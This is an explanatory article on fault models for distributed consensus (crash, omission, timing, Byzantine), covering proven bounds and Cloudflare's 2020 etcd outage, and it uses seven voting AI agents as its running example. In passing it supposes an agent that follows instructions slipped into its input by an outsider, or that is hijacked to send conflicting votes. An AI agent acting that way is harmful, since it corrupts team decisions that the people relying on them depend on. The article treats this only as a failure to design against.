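# Crash, omission, timing and Byzantine failures: choosing a fault model for systems that contain AI agents

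## What a fault model assumes, and the classes of failure

A distributed system is a group of components (computers, programs, sensors or, more recently, AI agents) that do a job together and coordinate only by sending messages. To keep the system working when components fail, its designer first chooses a fault model, which states the kinds of failure that may occur and the largest number of components that may fail. The standard kinds range from a component that halts cleanly, in a way the others can detect, to a Byzantine failure, in which a component may do anything at all, including lie and collude. Protecting against the worse kinds takes more components, more rounds of messages and more traffic, so the designer has to weigh the added protection against these demands. Designers of aircraft computers faced this choice in the 1970s, and it arises again with teams of AI agents, which can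 stall, lose their connection, give wrong answers, or follow instructions that an outsider has slipped into their input.

Suppose seven AI agents, each on its own machine, must decide together whether to approve a change to a live computer system. Each agent examines the change and reaches its own verdict before they exchange messages. At the end, they should all act on the same decision.

### What the seven agents have to achieve

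Computer scientists call this task agreement, or consensus. *Using Failure Detection and Consensus in the General Omission Failure Model* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Freiling, 2006) defines it by three conditions: every correct component eventually decides, no two components decide differently, and the decision is a value that some component proposed. A component is correct if it follows its specification throughout the run.

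*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1984) sets weaker conditions. Only the correct components have to decide the same value, and the starting values determine the outcome only when they are all the same. If the only options are "approve" and "reject", this rule about starting values is equivalent to the stricter one. A general treatment should require only the correct agents to match, because no protocol can control what an agent decides if that agent may do anything. Agreement will therefore mean that all correct agents decide the same valid value.

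These conditions are either safety conditions, which rule out some bad event, or liveness conditions, which require that some good event eventually happens. *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments* (Gärtner, 1999) illustrates both with a road junction, where safety means that two lights never show green at once and liveness means that a car waiting at red eventually gets to cross. An observer can identify when a safety condition was broken, but not when a liveness condition was, because liveness sets no deadline. For the seven agents, two correct agents acting on different decisions would breach safety, and a vote that never closes would breach liveness. The task needs both conditions because a team that never decides anything would still satisfy safety.

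Whether the team can meet both depends on what it can assume about time. Dwork and colleagues use two bounds, one on how long a message takes and one on how much faster one processor can run than another. In a synchronous system both bounds exist and the designer knows them, while in an asynchronous system neither exists. Partial synchrony falls between these. Either a bound exists but nobody knows its value, or the designer knows the value but it holds only from some unpredictable moment on, or only for a long enough period.

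In practice, synchronous and asynchronous systems differ in what an agent can conclude from a peer's silence. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, calculates how long an agent in a synchronous system must wait for a reply before it can declare that the peer has failed. If a message takes at most Δ and a peer takes at most σ to react, the agent must wait longer than 2Δ + σ after sending its request, and the network itself must never fail. If messages take at most 5 seconds and a peer reacts within 20, the wait is 30 seconds. In an asynchronous system no wait is long enough, because the agent can't tell a stopped peer from a very slow one.

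Dwork and colleagues warn against simply picking a time limit and counting every processor that misses it as faulty. If the limit is too short, all the processors may soon count as faulty, and the definition of agreement doesn't constrain what faulty processors decide.

### A failure is a departure from the specification

Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) calls a component faulty once its behaviour no longer matches its specification. The definition does not include cause or motive. If Agent 7 sends "approve" to three peers and "reject" to the other three, it has failed in the same way whether a memory chip flipped a bit, a programmer made a mistake, or someone took over the agent to split the vote.

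Equivocation means sending conflicting messages to different recipients, and it can happen without any intent to deceive. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a broken input unit that puts a marginal voltage on a wire shared by several processors, so that some read it as 0 and others as 1.

The definition depends on the specification, which is less clear-cut for an AI agent than for a flight computer. Suppose Agent 4 examines the change, misses a flaw and votes "approve". Agent 4 is correct if its specification is to report its own verdict consistently to every peer, but it has failed if its specification is to report whether the change is safe. Someone has to choose the specification before failures can be counted.

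In common usage, Gärtner explains, a fault is a low-level defect, such as a memory cell stuck at 0. It may put the system into an erroneous state, which may lead to a failure that others can see. But people often use the words interchangeably, and Gärtner quotes a 1991 complaint about this by Flaviu Cristian. "Fault model" is the standard term, even though its classes mostly describe failures.

Gärtner's survey also gives a cleaner way to think of a fault, as an extra step that the program can take. To model a crash, we add a variable *up* that starts as true and a step that sets it to false. Every normal step requires *up* to be true, so none can run after the crash. A set of these extra steps defines a class of faults, and adding steps to it makes the class worse.

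A fault model also limits how many components may be faulty. Schneider calls a system *t* fault tolerant if it meets its specification as long as no more than *t* components become faulty during the period of interest. This limit is usually written *f*, and the total number of components *n*. If more components become faulty, the system may keep working, but this is not guaranteed. Schneider prefers stating a limit to using statistics such as the mean time between failures because it makes the assumption explicit.

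### The classes, from a clean stop to arbitrary behaviour

The mildest class is the fail-stop failure, in which a component halts and the others can reliably tell that it has. For example, when Agent 1's machine overheats, a supervising program shuts the agent down before it sends anything wrong and sets a flag that the other six agents can read. The idea comes from *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983), which describes a processor that halts before the effects of an internal failure become visible.

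A year later, Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* split the idea into three properties. The processor halts instead of taking a wrong step that other processors could see. Any other processor can detect that it has halted. Part of its storage survives and remains readable by all, so another processor can continue the work. Schneider adds that real processors have none of these properties, and most are not even good approximations. Designers can build better approximations from several ordinary processors that check each other, but they cannot fully achieve these properties with finite hardware, because some finite number of failures could also disable all the error detection.

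In a crash failure, the process halts in the same way but without the signal. For example, if Agent 2 crashes after sending "approve" to only Agents 1, 3 and 4, then Agents 5, 6 and 7 get nothing. Dwork and colleagues allow for this, because their processors send to one peer at a time and can stop halfway through a broadcast. So a crash can leave the survivors with different information even though every message sent was true.

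Terminology can differ between sources, especially in older papers. Dwork and colleagues use "fail-stop" for what is now called a crash, while lecture notes from the University of New South Wales call a halt that clients cannot see "fail-silent".

A crashed component also stays down. Suppose instead that Agent 2 restarts with an empty memory, examines the change again and votes "reject". Its peers now hold two conflicting votes from one agent, which is much worse than if it had stayed silent.

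In an omission failure, the component keeps running its program correctly but some of its messages are lost. Delporte-Gallet and colleagues credit the idea to Vassos Hadzilacos and its generalisation to Perry and Toueg's *Distributed agreement in the presence of processor and communication faults* (1986). In a send omission, a message is lost on the way out, as when Agent 3 issues its verdict to all six peers but the copy for Agent 6 never enters the network. In a receive omission, a message is lost on the way in, as when Agent 6's verdict reaches Agent 4's machine but Agent 4's program never gets it. Overflowing buffers in the operating system can cause both. The general omission model permits both kinds of omission as well as crashes, so Agent 4 may miss some incoming verdicts and also lose some of its outgoing replies.

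A timing failure occurs when a component gives the correct response outside the specified time interval. For example, Agent 5's correct verdict might be due within 30 seconds but arrive after 90. A response can also come too early. If Agent 5 must close the vote after 30 seconds but its clock runs fast, it may close the vote after 10 and exclude verdicts that would have arrived on time.

Crash, omission and timing failures are called benign failures because none of them produces wrong content, but they can still do harm. A late "reject", for example, can do as much damage as a false "approve".

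The concept of Byzantine failure came from work on SIFT, an aircraft control computer, at the California research institute SRI. In *SIFT: Design and Analysis of a Fault Tolerant Computer for Aircraft Control*, Wensley, Lamport, Goldberg and colleagues (1978) observed that earlier studies had concentrated on simple defects, such as a single line stuck at one or zero, while modern chips could fail in complex and subtle ways. So they made no assumptions about how a unit fails, and distinguished only between failed and working units.

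*Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) turned the difficulty into a precise problem. Each processor holds a private value, and processors can communicate only in pairs. Some unknown subset may send false information, but all the working processors must end up with the same list of values. Three processors cannot tolerate a faulty one if it sends inconsistent information to the other two. According to a note Lamport later wrote on the paper, people had generally assumed until then that three could tolerate one faulty processor.

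*The Byzantine Generals Problem* introduced the name "Byzantine" in 1982, with a story about generals camped around a city, some of them traitors. The generals were originally Albanian, but Lamport changed this after a colleague pointed out that there are Albanians outside Albania. In a note on the paper, Lamport says he wrote it mainly to name the problem, because he had noticed how much attention a good story had brought to another puzzle.

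A Byzantine component may behave in any way, alone or in collusion with others. Agent 7 can equivocate about its own verdict, as above. It can also misreport another agent's verdict, for example by telling Agent 1 that Agent 4 voted "reject" when Agent 4 voted "approve". Agent 1 then has conflicting reports from Agent 4 and Agent 7, and cannot tell from them which agent is at fault.

Even the Byzantine model limits what a faulty component can do. Lamport and colleagues assume that a faulty general cannot block or alter messages between two others, and that a receiver always knows who sent a message. The component's own behavior can be "anything at all", but it does not control the network.

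Digital signatures narrow Byzantine failure to a separate class, authenticated Byzantine failure, in which a component can still behave arbitrarily but cannot forge a correct component's signature. Agent 6 can still sign "approve" for three peers and "reject" for three others, but if those peers compare votes, they will find Agent 6's signature on both. Agent 6 also cannot alter Agent 4's signed verdict while relaying it, though it can refuse to relay it. Lamport and colleagues allow faulty components to forge each other's signatures, so collusion remains possible.

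The definition of failure leaves out motive, but how strong a signature must be depends on whether a forgery would be accidental or deliberate. For random malfunctions, Lamport and colleagues offer a simple scheme. Messages are positive whole numbers below *P*, a power of two. Each component holds its own random odd number *K* below *P* and signs message *M* with *M* × *K* mod *P*. A broken processor that does not have *K* in its memory should produce the right signature with a probability of about 1/*P*.

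The scheme is worthless against an intelligent forger. Checking a signature requires the inverse of *K*, and anyone who has the inverse can compute *K* and forge signatures. Signing becomes a cryptography problem when the forger is what Lamport and colleagues call a "malicious intelligence". A signature that rules out forgery by a buggy Agent 6 may therefore do nothing to stop a hijacked Agent 6.

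### Each class contains the milder ones

These classes form a chain, which Videla (2013), in *Failure modes in distributed systems*, writes out in one line. In the present terms it reads:

fail-stop ⊂ crash ⊂ omission ⊂ timing ⊂ authenticated Byzantine ⊂ Byzantine

The symbol ⊂ means that every behaviour in the class on its left also belongs to the class on its right. A fail-stop failure is a crash that comes with a signal. A crash looks to the rest of the system like an omission of all messages from some point on. A lost message is a late message with an infinite delay. An agent that may do anything may also be late, and removing signatures only increases what it can do undetected. General omission contains both send omission and receive omission, neither of which contains the other. Gärtner traces the practice of sorting faults into a hierarchy to Cristian's 1991 article, among others.

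A protocol that tolerates a worse class of failure also tolerates a milder one, because every run with milder failures is among the runs the protocol already handles. Dwork and colleagues use this rule when they note that synchronous protocols exist for authenticated Byzantine failures, and "therefore" for crashes and omissions too.

If no protocol can tolerate a mild class of failure, none can tolerate a class that contains it. The best-known example is that no deterministic protocol (one that makes no random choices) can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous system if even one component may crash. The same impossibility therefore holds for omission and Byzantine failures.

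Both rules hold only while the number of components, the number of failures, the timing assumptions and the task stay the same. The task is the easiest of these to change without noticing. Suppose Agent 4 has receive omissions and, having missed half the votes, decides "approve" while the six correct agents decide "reject". This satisfies the definition used by Dwork and colleagues, under which only correct agents have to match, but it violates the stricter rule of Delporte-Gallet and colleagues, that no two components decide differently. A Byzantine protocol doesn't guarantee anything about what a failing component decides, so an engineer who replaces an omission protocol with a Byzantine one may lose a guarantee that the old protocol gave.

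Timing models can also be ordered by how much they assume. Gärtner calls the asynchronous model the weakest, meaning that it assumes least, and points out that methods designed for it also work in the other models.

For failure classes, "milder" and "worse" are clearer terms than "weak" and "strong", which writers use in opposite senses even when they agree on the substance. Schneider calls Byzantine failure the "weakest possible assumption" because it assumes nothing about the faulty component, while Delporte-Gallet and colleagues call the same model "strictly stronger" than omission because it allows more behaviour.

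### Where a single ladder is too simple

An engineer using the chain may ask how far up it a given agent belongs, and sometimes that question has no good answer. Powell separates failures in the timing of a component's output from failures in its content, whereas the chain combines the two.

In the time domain, a component may behave correctly, stop, omit some messages, be early or late, or behave arbitrarily. In the value domain, it may behave correctly, produce recognisably invalid output, or produce a valid-looking message that is wrong. Powell divides the valid-looking errors into wrong data and wrong information about who sent the data, who originated it or when it was created. The table places some behaviours of a single agent on these two axes and adds a column for whether its peers receive contradictory content.

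| Behaviour of one agent | Time domain | Value domain | Contradictory content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts halfway through a broadcast | stopping | none | no, but some peers get nothing |
| Answers after the deadline | late, if there is a known bound | none | no |
| Sends text that no peer's software can read | none | recognisable error | no |
| Sends every peer the same wrong verdict | none | undetected error in the data | no |
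| Sends "approve" to some peers, "reject" to others | none | undetected error in the data | yes |
| Presents yesterday's vote as today's | none | undetected error in the creation time | not necessarily |

Powell lists timing failures (the row for lateness) only for systems with known time bounds. An agent can be late only if the specification says when its answer is due, so whoever writes the specification decides whether timing failures exist. An asynchronous system has no such bounds and therefore no timing failures. In that case, Agent 5's 90-second answer does not count as late, and the protocol has to accommodate it.

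Unreadable text is a value failure on Powell's axes. If the receiving software checks the format and discards whatever it cannot read, the failure becomes an omission for the rest of the system, which receives no message. The class of a failure therefore depends partly on where in the system it is observed. A format check does not catch a well-formed "approve" that should have been "reject", so that error remains a value failure.

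The agent that sends everyone the same wrong verdict has to be Byzantine on the ladder, because every milder class forbids wrong content. Yet it never equivocates, and equivocation is what makes Byzantine agreement so hard. Videla also sorts failures by whether all users see the same thing, and classes Byzantine failures as inconsistent and the rest as consistent. Both groupings have exceptions. Agent 2, which died halfway through its broadcast, looked different to different peers without sending a false message, and an agent that is wrong in the same way to everyone is Byzantine but consistent.

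Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a Byzantine protocol can only ensure that every processor uses the *same* meaningless value. If Agent 4 wrongly tells the other six agents that the change passed its tests, the protocol will deliver that report unchanged to each of them. The other agents may still outvote Agent 4, but if enough of them make the same mistake, the team will reach agreement as specified and approve a bad change.

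## The cost of tolerating crash, omission and timing failures

Tolerating crashes in a synchronous system takes the fewest components. The seven agents can still reach agreement if six of them crash, because no agent sends anything false and the last one running can act on whatever it has received. Agreement takes longer, though, because the agents need extra rounds of messages to make sure they all have the same information.

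### Crashes when message delay has a known bound

In a simple protocol for this case, each agent keeps a list of the verdicts it knows. In every round, it sends its list to all the others and adds any new verdicts it receives. After the last round, all agents apply the same rule to their lists, such as "reject if anyone voted to reject". Agents with the same list make the same decision, so the protocol only has to run until the lists match.

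Suppose at most two agents may crash, and only Agent 1 voted "reject". In round 1, Agent 1 crashes after its message has reached only Agent 2. In round 2, Agent 2 crashes after reaching only Agent 3. If the agents decided after round 2, Agent 3 would reject the change and Agents 4 to 7 would approve it. But no more agents can crash, so Agent 3's list reaches all the others in round 3. More generally, if at most *f* agents crash, at least one of *f* + 1 rounds has no crash. After that round, the lists match and remain identical.

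Improving the protocol can't reduce the worst case by much. HajiAghayi, Kowalski and Olkowski (2022), in *Improved Communication Complexity of Fault-Tolerant Consensus*, credit Fischer and Lynch with proving that no deterministic protocol finishes within *f* rounds in every run. According to *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures* (2026), the exact worst case is the smaller of *f* + 1 and *n* − 1 rounds. The smaller number is *n* − 1 only when all but one of the components may crash. With seven agents and *f* = 6, six rounds are enough, because a crash in every round would leave only one agent, which would have no other agent to disagree with.

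With the earlier assumptions of 5 seconds for a message and 20 for a reaction, a round takes up to 25 seconds. Tolerating two crashes takes up to 75 seconds, and tolerating six takes up to 150. Each full exchange among seven agents requires 42 messages.

### A crashed agent and a slow one

This protocol works only if the agents can tell when a round is over. When message delay is bounded, Agent 4 can conclude that Agent 1 has crashed if it has heard nothing from it after 25 seconds. Without a bound, Agent 1 may only be slow. If Agent 4 then decides without waiting longer, Agent 1's "reject" may already have reached another agent that acts on it. If Agent 4 keeps waiting, it may wait forever.

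Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved the impossibility result mentioned earlier, that no deterministic protocol avoids this problem, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985). They assume that the network delivers every message exactly once, though possibly after a very long delay, and that at most one process crashes. The processes have no synchronised clocks and cannot detect a crash.

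Their proof follows the states that the system can pass through. A state is bivalent if both decisions are still possible from it, and univalent if only one is. Some starting state must be bivalent. The starting states can be lined up from "all reject" to "all approve", changing one agent's verdict at a time. If every one of them were univalent, two neighbours in the line would lead to opposite decisions while differing only in, say, Agent 4's verdict. But if Agent 4 never takes a step, the other six see the same thing in both cases and have to decide without Agent 4, so they make the same decision in both, which contradicts the claim that the two states lead to opposite decisions.

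The next part of the argument shows that the system can stay bivalent. Suppose it is bivalent and a message is waiting for Agent 4. The network can always delay this message and then deliver it so that both decisions remain possible. If it couldn't, there would be a moment when one step by one agent determined the decision. Delivering the message before that step would make the decision "reject", and delivering it after would make the decision "approve". The step must belong to Agent 4, because steps by two different agents lead to the same state in either order. But if Agent 4 stops responding at that moment, the other six must decide without it, since it may have crashed. Whatever they decide, Agent 4 can then resume and take its steps in the order that leads to the opposite decision.

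Repeating this for one waiting message after another produces a run in which every message arrives and no agent crashes, yet no agent ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to prevent a decision, because each agent must be ready to go on without any one of the others.

Fischer and colleagues also give a protocol that works if a majority of the processes are alive at the start and none dies later, so the impossibility depends on a process dying during the run. Randomised protocols can also reach agreement in an asynchronous system, in a constant expected number of rounds for *f* below *n*/2, according to a table of known bounds on the research blog Decentralized Thoughts. A run that never ends is still possible, but its probability is zero.

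The other option is to assume partial synchrony, which requires more components. Suppose a team has six agents, of which three may crash. Agents 1 to 3 vote "approve" and Agents 4 to 6 vote "reject". If Agents 4 to 6 are silent, Agents 1 to 3 must eventually decide by themselves, and they approve. Likewise, if Agents 1 to 3 are silent, Agents 4 to 6 reject. If no agent has crashed but messages between the two halves take very long, each half decides alone and the team ends up with two conflicting decisions.

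Adding a seventh agent removes the problem. With *f* = 3, an agent can wait for four verdicts, counting its own, and any two groups of four out of seven share at least one member. Dwork and colleagues proved that *n* = 2*f* + 1 is both necessary and sufficient here. Their protocols prevent correct processors from disagreeing, however late the messages are, and the protocols finish once the delay bound holds. So seven agents can tolerate six crashes if the designer can trust a time limit, but only three otherwise.

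Uncertainty about message delay causes this increase. Dwork and colleagues found that agreement was again possible with any number of crashes when only the processors' speeds varied and the bound on message delay was kept. They also found that, under partial synchrony, omissions require the same 2*f* + 1 components as crashes. A designer who already does not assume a known delay bound can therefore tolerate omissions without adding agents.

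### Omissions and the two-server argument

In a synchronous system, by contrast, tolerating omissions can be much harder than tolerating crashes alone. Engineers often use a primary-backup design, in which one server carries out requests and passes each one to a second server, which takes over if the first stops sending messages. A post on Decentralized Thoughts (2020) explains why a version designed only for crashes fails when omissions are possible. If servers can only crash, a missing message proves that the sender has crashed, but if they can also fail to send or receive messages, the receiver may be at fault and cannot detect this by itself. A faulty primary could also lose its messages to the backup, confirm a request to the client and then crash, leaving the client with a confirmation of a request that no surviving server has recorded.

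Suppose the agents record the team's decision on two servers, Server 1 (the primary) and Server 2 (the backup), and one of the servers may be faulty. This example is enough to show which failures can and can't be tolerated. Another post on Decentralized Thoughts goes through the possible failures one at a time.

If only send omissions can occur, Server 1 sends a short heartbeat message at a fixed interval. If the interval is 10 seconds and messages take at most 5 seconds to arrive, Server 2 detects a failure after 15 seconds without a heartbeat. The fault must be in Server 1's sending, because Server 2 can't fail to receive a message under this model. Server 2 reports the failure to Server 1, which can still receive messages, and Server 1 halts. Server 2 also sends the agents its own copy of each reply, in case the primary's copy gets lost.

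If only receive omissions can occur, Server 2 sends the heartbeat to Server 1 instead. When Server 1 stops receiving heartbeats, it must be the faulty server, since Server 2's outgoing messages never fail. Server 1 can still send, so it reports that it is faulty and halts. The agents send their requests to both servers, and Server 2 forwards them, so losing one copy doesn't matter. In both cases the servers can identify which of them has failed.

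This is no longer possible if a faulty server may have either kind of omission, even though it never has both. When messages from Server 2 fail to reach Server 1, Server 2 may be failing to send or Server 1 may be failing to receive. The proof that no protocol can get around this compares three situations, or "worlds":

- **World A.** Server 1 has receive omissions and gets no messages at all. Agent 2 submits "reject". Only one server is faulty, so the system has to keep working, and Server 2 must record "reject" and confirm it alone.
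- **World B.** Server 2 has send omissions and none of its messages get out. Agent 1 submits "approve". Server 1 must record "approve" and confirm it alone.
- **The hybrid world.** Server 2 has send omissions that stop its messages to Server 1 but not its replies to Agent 2. Agent 2 submits "reject" first. To Agent 2 and Server 2, everything looks like World A, so they record "reject". Then Agent 1 submits "approve". To Agent 1 and Server 1, everything looks like World B, so they record "approve".

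The servers now hold two different decisions, although only one server was faulty. An agent could in principle pass information from one server to the other, but the argument assumes that clients can also suffer omission failures, so those messages can be lost. Server 2 may notice the conflict when "approve" arrives, but it can't warn Server 1. Better heartbeats would not help, because any protocol that completes the request in Worlds A and B will complete both requests in the hybrid world.

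The same argument rules out every *f* of *n*/2 or more. If only send omissions or only receive omissions can occur, any *f* below *n* is tolerable. With seven agents, the limit is three faulty agents when both kinds of omission can occur and six when only one kind can.

### When faulty components must agree too

In the hybrid world, the stray "reject" is on the faulty server, so it violates only uniform agreement, the stricter definition that binds faulty components too. The majority bound applies to this definition. If only the correct components have to match, Decentralized Thoughts gives *f* < *n* for omissions as well. *Multivalued Consensus* (2026) reports a similar drop for reliable broadcast when messages can be delayed and only send omissions occur. Requiring uniformity reduces the number of faults a protocol can tolerate from any *f* below *n* to only *f* below *n*/2.

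The table shows how many of the seven agents may fail in each case.

| Failures | Delay bound known | Delay bound holds only eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 6 | 3 |
| Send omissions only, or receive omissions only | 6 | 3 |
| Either kind of omission, uniform agreement | 3 | 3 |
| Either kind of omission, only correct agents must match | 6 | 3 |

The rule an engineer needs depends on what a faulty agent can do with its decision. If Agent 4 can install the change on the live system by itself, its decision can affect the system even if the agent is faulty, so the agreement has to be uniform. If a separate program installs the change, that program can compare several reports first. The 2020 post on Decentralized Thoughts describes such a protocol, in which the client waits for the same output from *f* + 1 replicas. With *f* = 3, the program would wait for four matching reports, at least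 one of which comes from a correct agent.

The post contrasts two ways of protecting a decision when the primary may fail. In lock-commit, a replica commits to a value only after *n* − *f* replicas have stored it. A later primary must also receive messages from *n* − *f* replicas. With seven agents and *f* = 3, any two groups of four overlap, so the new primary will receive the earlier value. In commit-notify, a replica commits at once and then notifies all the others, and a new primary takes over only after waiting long enough for the notification to arrive. Commit-notify is one round faster, but it is safe only while the delay bound holds. It also does not give uniform agreement, because a replica may commit and then crash before notifying any others.

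Omissions also make record-keeping harder. A crashed agent stays silent, so its peers can permanently exclude it. *Deterministic Fault-Tolerant Local Load Balancing and its Applications against Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) points out that an omission can end, because a link that fails in one round may work again later. Its consensus protocol therefore labels processes "active" or "suspected". A process becomes suspected when it fails to receive a message from a neighbour, even if the neighbour was at fault.

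### The gap in messages

Tolerating crashes and tolerating omissions also require different numbers of messages. When components can only crash, they don't all need to message each other. *Deterministic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Linear Time and Communication* (2023) cites a deterministic protocol by Chlebus and Kowalski that sends on the order of *n* log⁵ *n* messages. Deciding quickly takes more messages, however. The same paper cites a proof by Dolev and Lenzen that any crash-tolerant protocol deciding in exactly *f* + 1 rounds sends on the order of *n*²*f* messages in the worst case.

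Random choices can reduce the number of rounds. HajiAghayi and colleagues designed a randomised protocol that tolerates crashes and takes about √*n* rounds and about *n*^1.5 bits of communication in total, ignoring logarithmic factors. It works even against an adversary that watches the run and chooses which processes to crash along the way.

If a fixed share of the components may fail by omission, every protocol needs a quadratic number of messages in the worst case. *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) proves that every deterministic protocol has runs in which the correct components send at least *f*²/32 messages, where *f* is the number of components that may fail. The proof needs only omission failures, and it covers even a very weak form of agreement, in which the starting values determine the outcome only if they are all the same and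 no component fails. *Nearly-Optimal Consensus Tolerating Adaptive Omissions* (Hajiaghayi, Kowalski and Olkowski, 2024) cites a matching result by Abraham and colleagues for randomised protocols, which need on the order of *f*² messages to succeed with a probability a fixed amount above 3/4. The gap between crash and omission failures is therefore proven for both deterministic and randomised protocols.

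The reason is the same ambiguity as with the two servers. In the proof by Civit and colleagues, a group of *f*/4 faulty processes stops receiving messages from outside the group. If the correct processes send fewer than *f*²/32 messages, more than half of the group's members each miss fewer than *f*/2 of them. For any such process, there is another possible run in which it is correct and the senders of the missing messages are faulty, with the total number of faulty processes still within the limit. The process can't tell these runs apart, so it has to decide as though it were correct, and match the others. The proof then cuts off two groups so that one decides 0 and the other decides 1, and the correct processes can't match both.

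*Reaching Univalency with Subquadratic Communication* (Lewis-Pye, 2026) attributes the quadratic number of messages to spreading the outcome rather than settling it. Ensuring that every correct processor receives at least one message takes on the order of *f*² + *n* messages. If three agents may drop messages they send, at least four must write to Agent 4 to guarantee that it hears the result. For crashes alone, Lewis-Pye cites a broadcast protocol that needs only on the order of *n* messages.

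Randomised protocols show no such gap in the number of rounds. Hajiaghayi and colleagues built one that tolerates omissions and uses on the order of √*n* log² *n* rounds and *n*² log³ *n* bits. The best earlier protocol, from 1983, took on the order of *n* rounds. Their main result requires fewer than one process in thirty to be faulty, so it doesn't cover a team of seven with even one faulty process.

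For a small team, the gap in message counts makes no practical difference. The bound of *f*²/32 comes to about one message when *f* = 6, and the proof assumes an *f* of at least 8. The logarithmic factors matter even for large systems. The randomised crash protocol sends on the order of *n*^1.5 log^6.5 *n* messages, which, ignoring constant factors, falls below *n*² only when *n* exceeds about 10²². The deterministic protocol of Chlebus and Kowalski falls below *n*² at somewhere between a few hundred thousand and several million components, depending on the base of the logarithm. An engineer with seven agents can ignore the message bounds and choose between crash and omission based on the number of agents and what a silence means.

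### Late messages and signals at the edge of the specification

A designer can deal with late messages by raising the time limit or by discarding whatever misses it. Raising the limit slows down every round. Suppose a message takes at most *d*, and agents measure time by counting their own steps, which may take up to *C* times as long on one machine as on another. An agent has to count enough steps to cover *d* even at full speed. If it is running slowly, the same count can take up to *C* × *d*. With *d* = 5 seconds, *C* = 2 and *f* = 2, three rounds may take 30 seconds instead of 15.

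Discarding late messages turns a timing failure into an omission, which protocols for omissions can handle. *Atomic broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1995) starts with a protocol for omissions and extends it to timing failures, then to authenticated Byzantine failures.

Discarding late messages works cleanly only if all receivers agree on which messages are late. Kopetz (2004), in *The Fault Hypothesis for the Time-Triggered Architecture*, describes "slightly-out-of-specification" failures, in which receivers disagree. A specification sets limits on a signal's arrival time or voltage. Every correct receiver accepts all signals within these limits, but real receivers also accept signals slightly outside them, by a margin that varies from one receiver to the next. Some receivers therefore accept a signal just outside the limits while others reject it. In Kopetz's example, a car with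 electronically controlled brakes turns if the two left brakes accept a marginal command and the two right brakes reject it.

The same could happen to the seven agents. Suppose verdicts are due within 30 seconds, and Agent 5's "approve" arrives after 30.2 seconds, when the other six agents have split three to three. Three agents have slightly slow clocks and accept it, so they count four votes to three and approve the change. The other three discard it, see a tie and reject the change. All six followed the specification and Agent 5 reported its true verdict, yet correct agents have reached different decisions.

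A vote that some peers accept and others discard has the same effect as a send omission to the peers that discard it. The agents' lists can still converge if they pass on what they have accepted before deciding, as in the list-sharing protocol above, but with a single round of voting the lists may stay different.

Kopetz's remedy is a guardian, a separate device in the communication system that blocks signals sent at the wrong time, so that all receivers get the signal or none do. In fault-injection experiments, where engineers deliberately cause faults in hardware or software, components without any error detector failed silently about 50 times for every non-silent failure. A guardian local to each component raised the ratio to about 1,000 to 1, and with an independent central guardian the experimenters had seen no non-silent failures. The guardian has to be independent of the component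 it monitors, because a shared fault could disable both.

### Cloudflare's outage of November 2020

On 2 November 2020, a partly broken network switch led to an outage of six hours and 33 minutes at Cloudflare, a company that runs internet infrastructure. In Cloudflare's own report, *A Byzantine failure in the real world*, Lianza and Snook write that the success rate of API requests fell at times to 75 percent and that the customer dashboard became up to 80 times slower than normal.

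At 14:43 UTC, the switch began failing to forward some of the packets it received, though some of its control functions kept running. Each server in the rack was connected to two switches and divided its traffic between them. If the switch had failed completely, its links would have gone down and all traffic would have moved to the other switch. Because it failed only partially, the servers kept using it and lost some of their messages.

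One of these servers belonged to a three-node cluster running etcd, a database that other systems use for coordination. Etcd relies on Raft, a protocol in which one node acts as leader and the others elect a new leader when they stop receiving its messages. Node 3 was the leader. Nodes 1 and 3 lost contact with each other because their messages went through the bad switch, but Node 2 could still reach both. *MultiPaxos Made Complete* (2024) calls this a partial network partition and cites the Cloudflare outage as a notable example.

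When Node 1 stopped receiving messages from Node 3, it started an election and voted for itself. Node 2, which was still receiving them, voted for Node 3. No candidate that Node 1 could reach won, so Node 1 kept starting elections, each of which blocked all writes. The cluster was read-only until the switch recovered by itself, six minutes after it had failed.

Most of the outage came from the database problems that followed. Two database clusters could no longer use etcd to report that their main copy was healthy, so an automatic system promoted a replica in each. The promotions lost no data, but a defect in Cloudflare's cluster software meant that every other replica then had to be rebuilt. One of the databases handled logins and depended on a replica to share the load, so its new main copy was overwhelmed until the first rebuilt replica came online at 21:20. In the meantime, engineers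 reduced the load by sending some requests to a second data centre.

Lianza and Snook first called this a Byzantine failure because the nodes had conflicting views. In a postscript, they reported that other specialists considered it an omission failure. The specialists were right, because no node sent anything false. Node 1 had in fact lost contact with the leader while Node 2 had not, and the nodes had different information only because messages between two of them had disappeared.

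The cluster also had enough nodes to tolerate the failure. If Node 1 is counted as the node with omission failures, then *f* = 1 and *n* = 3 = 2*f* + 1, and Nodes 2 and 3 formed a working majority throughout. The cluster preserved safety by keeping its data consistent. It lost liveness because Node 1 treated the leader's silence as a crash, and Raft's election rules let one mistaken node unseat a leader that the majority could still reach.

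Two additions to Raft fix this. PreVote makes a node check with the others whether it could win an election before starting one. Node 2 would have rejected the request because it was still receiving messages from Node 3. CheckQuorum makes a leader step down if it loses contact with a majority, which prevents a different deadlock that PreVote can cause by itself. Neither addition needs an extra node. A Byzantine protocol would have needed at least four nodes to protect against false messages, which no node sent in this incident.

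Cloudflare has since tried a more thorough change. Larisch, Halley and Leite report in *Introducing Meerkat* that leaders became unavailable in several incidents at the company, and that it is hard to choose a time-out for a worldwide network. If the time-out is shorter than the actual delay, nodes keep replacing a healthy leader, and if it is too long, writes stop for a long time after a real failure. Their experimental system, Meerkat, uses a protocol called QuePaxa in which any replica can complete a write, so a slow or silent leader never blocks the others. Meerkat still needs 2*f* + 1 machines and doesn't tolerate Byzantine failures. A write through the leader usually takes one round trip to a majority of the replicas, and a write through any other replica takes three or more.

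## The cost of tolerating Byzantine failures and mixtures

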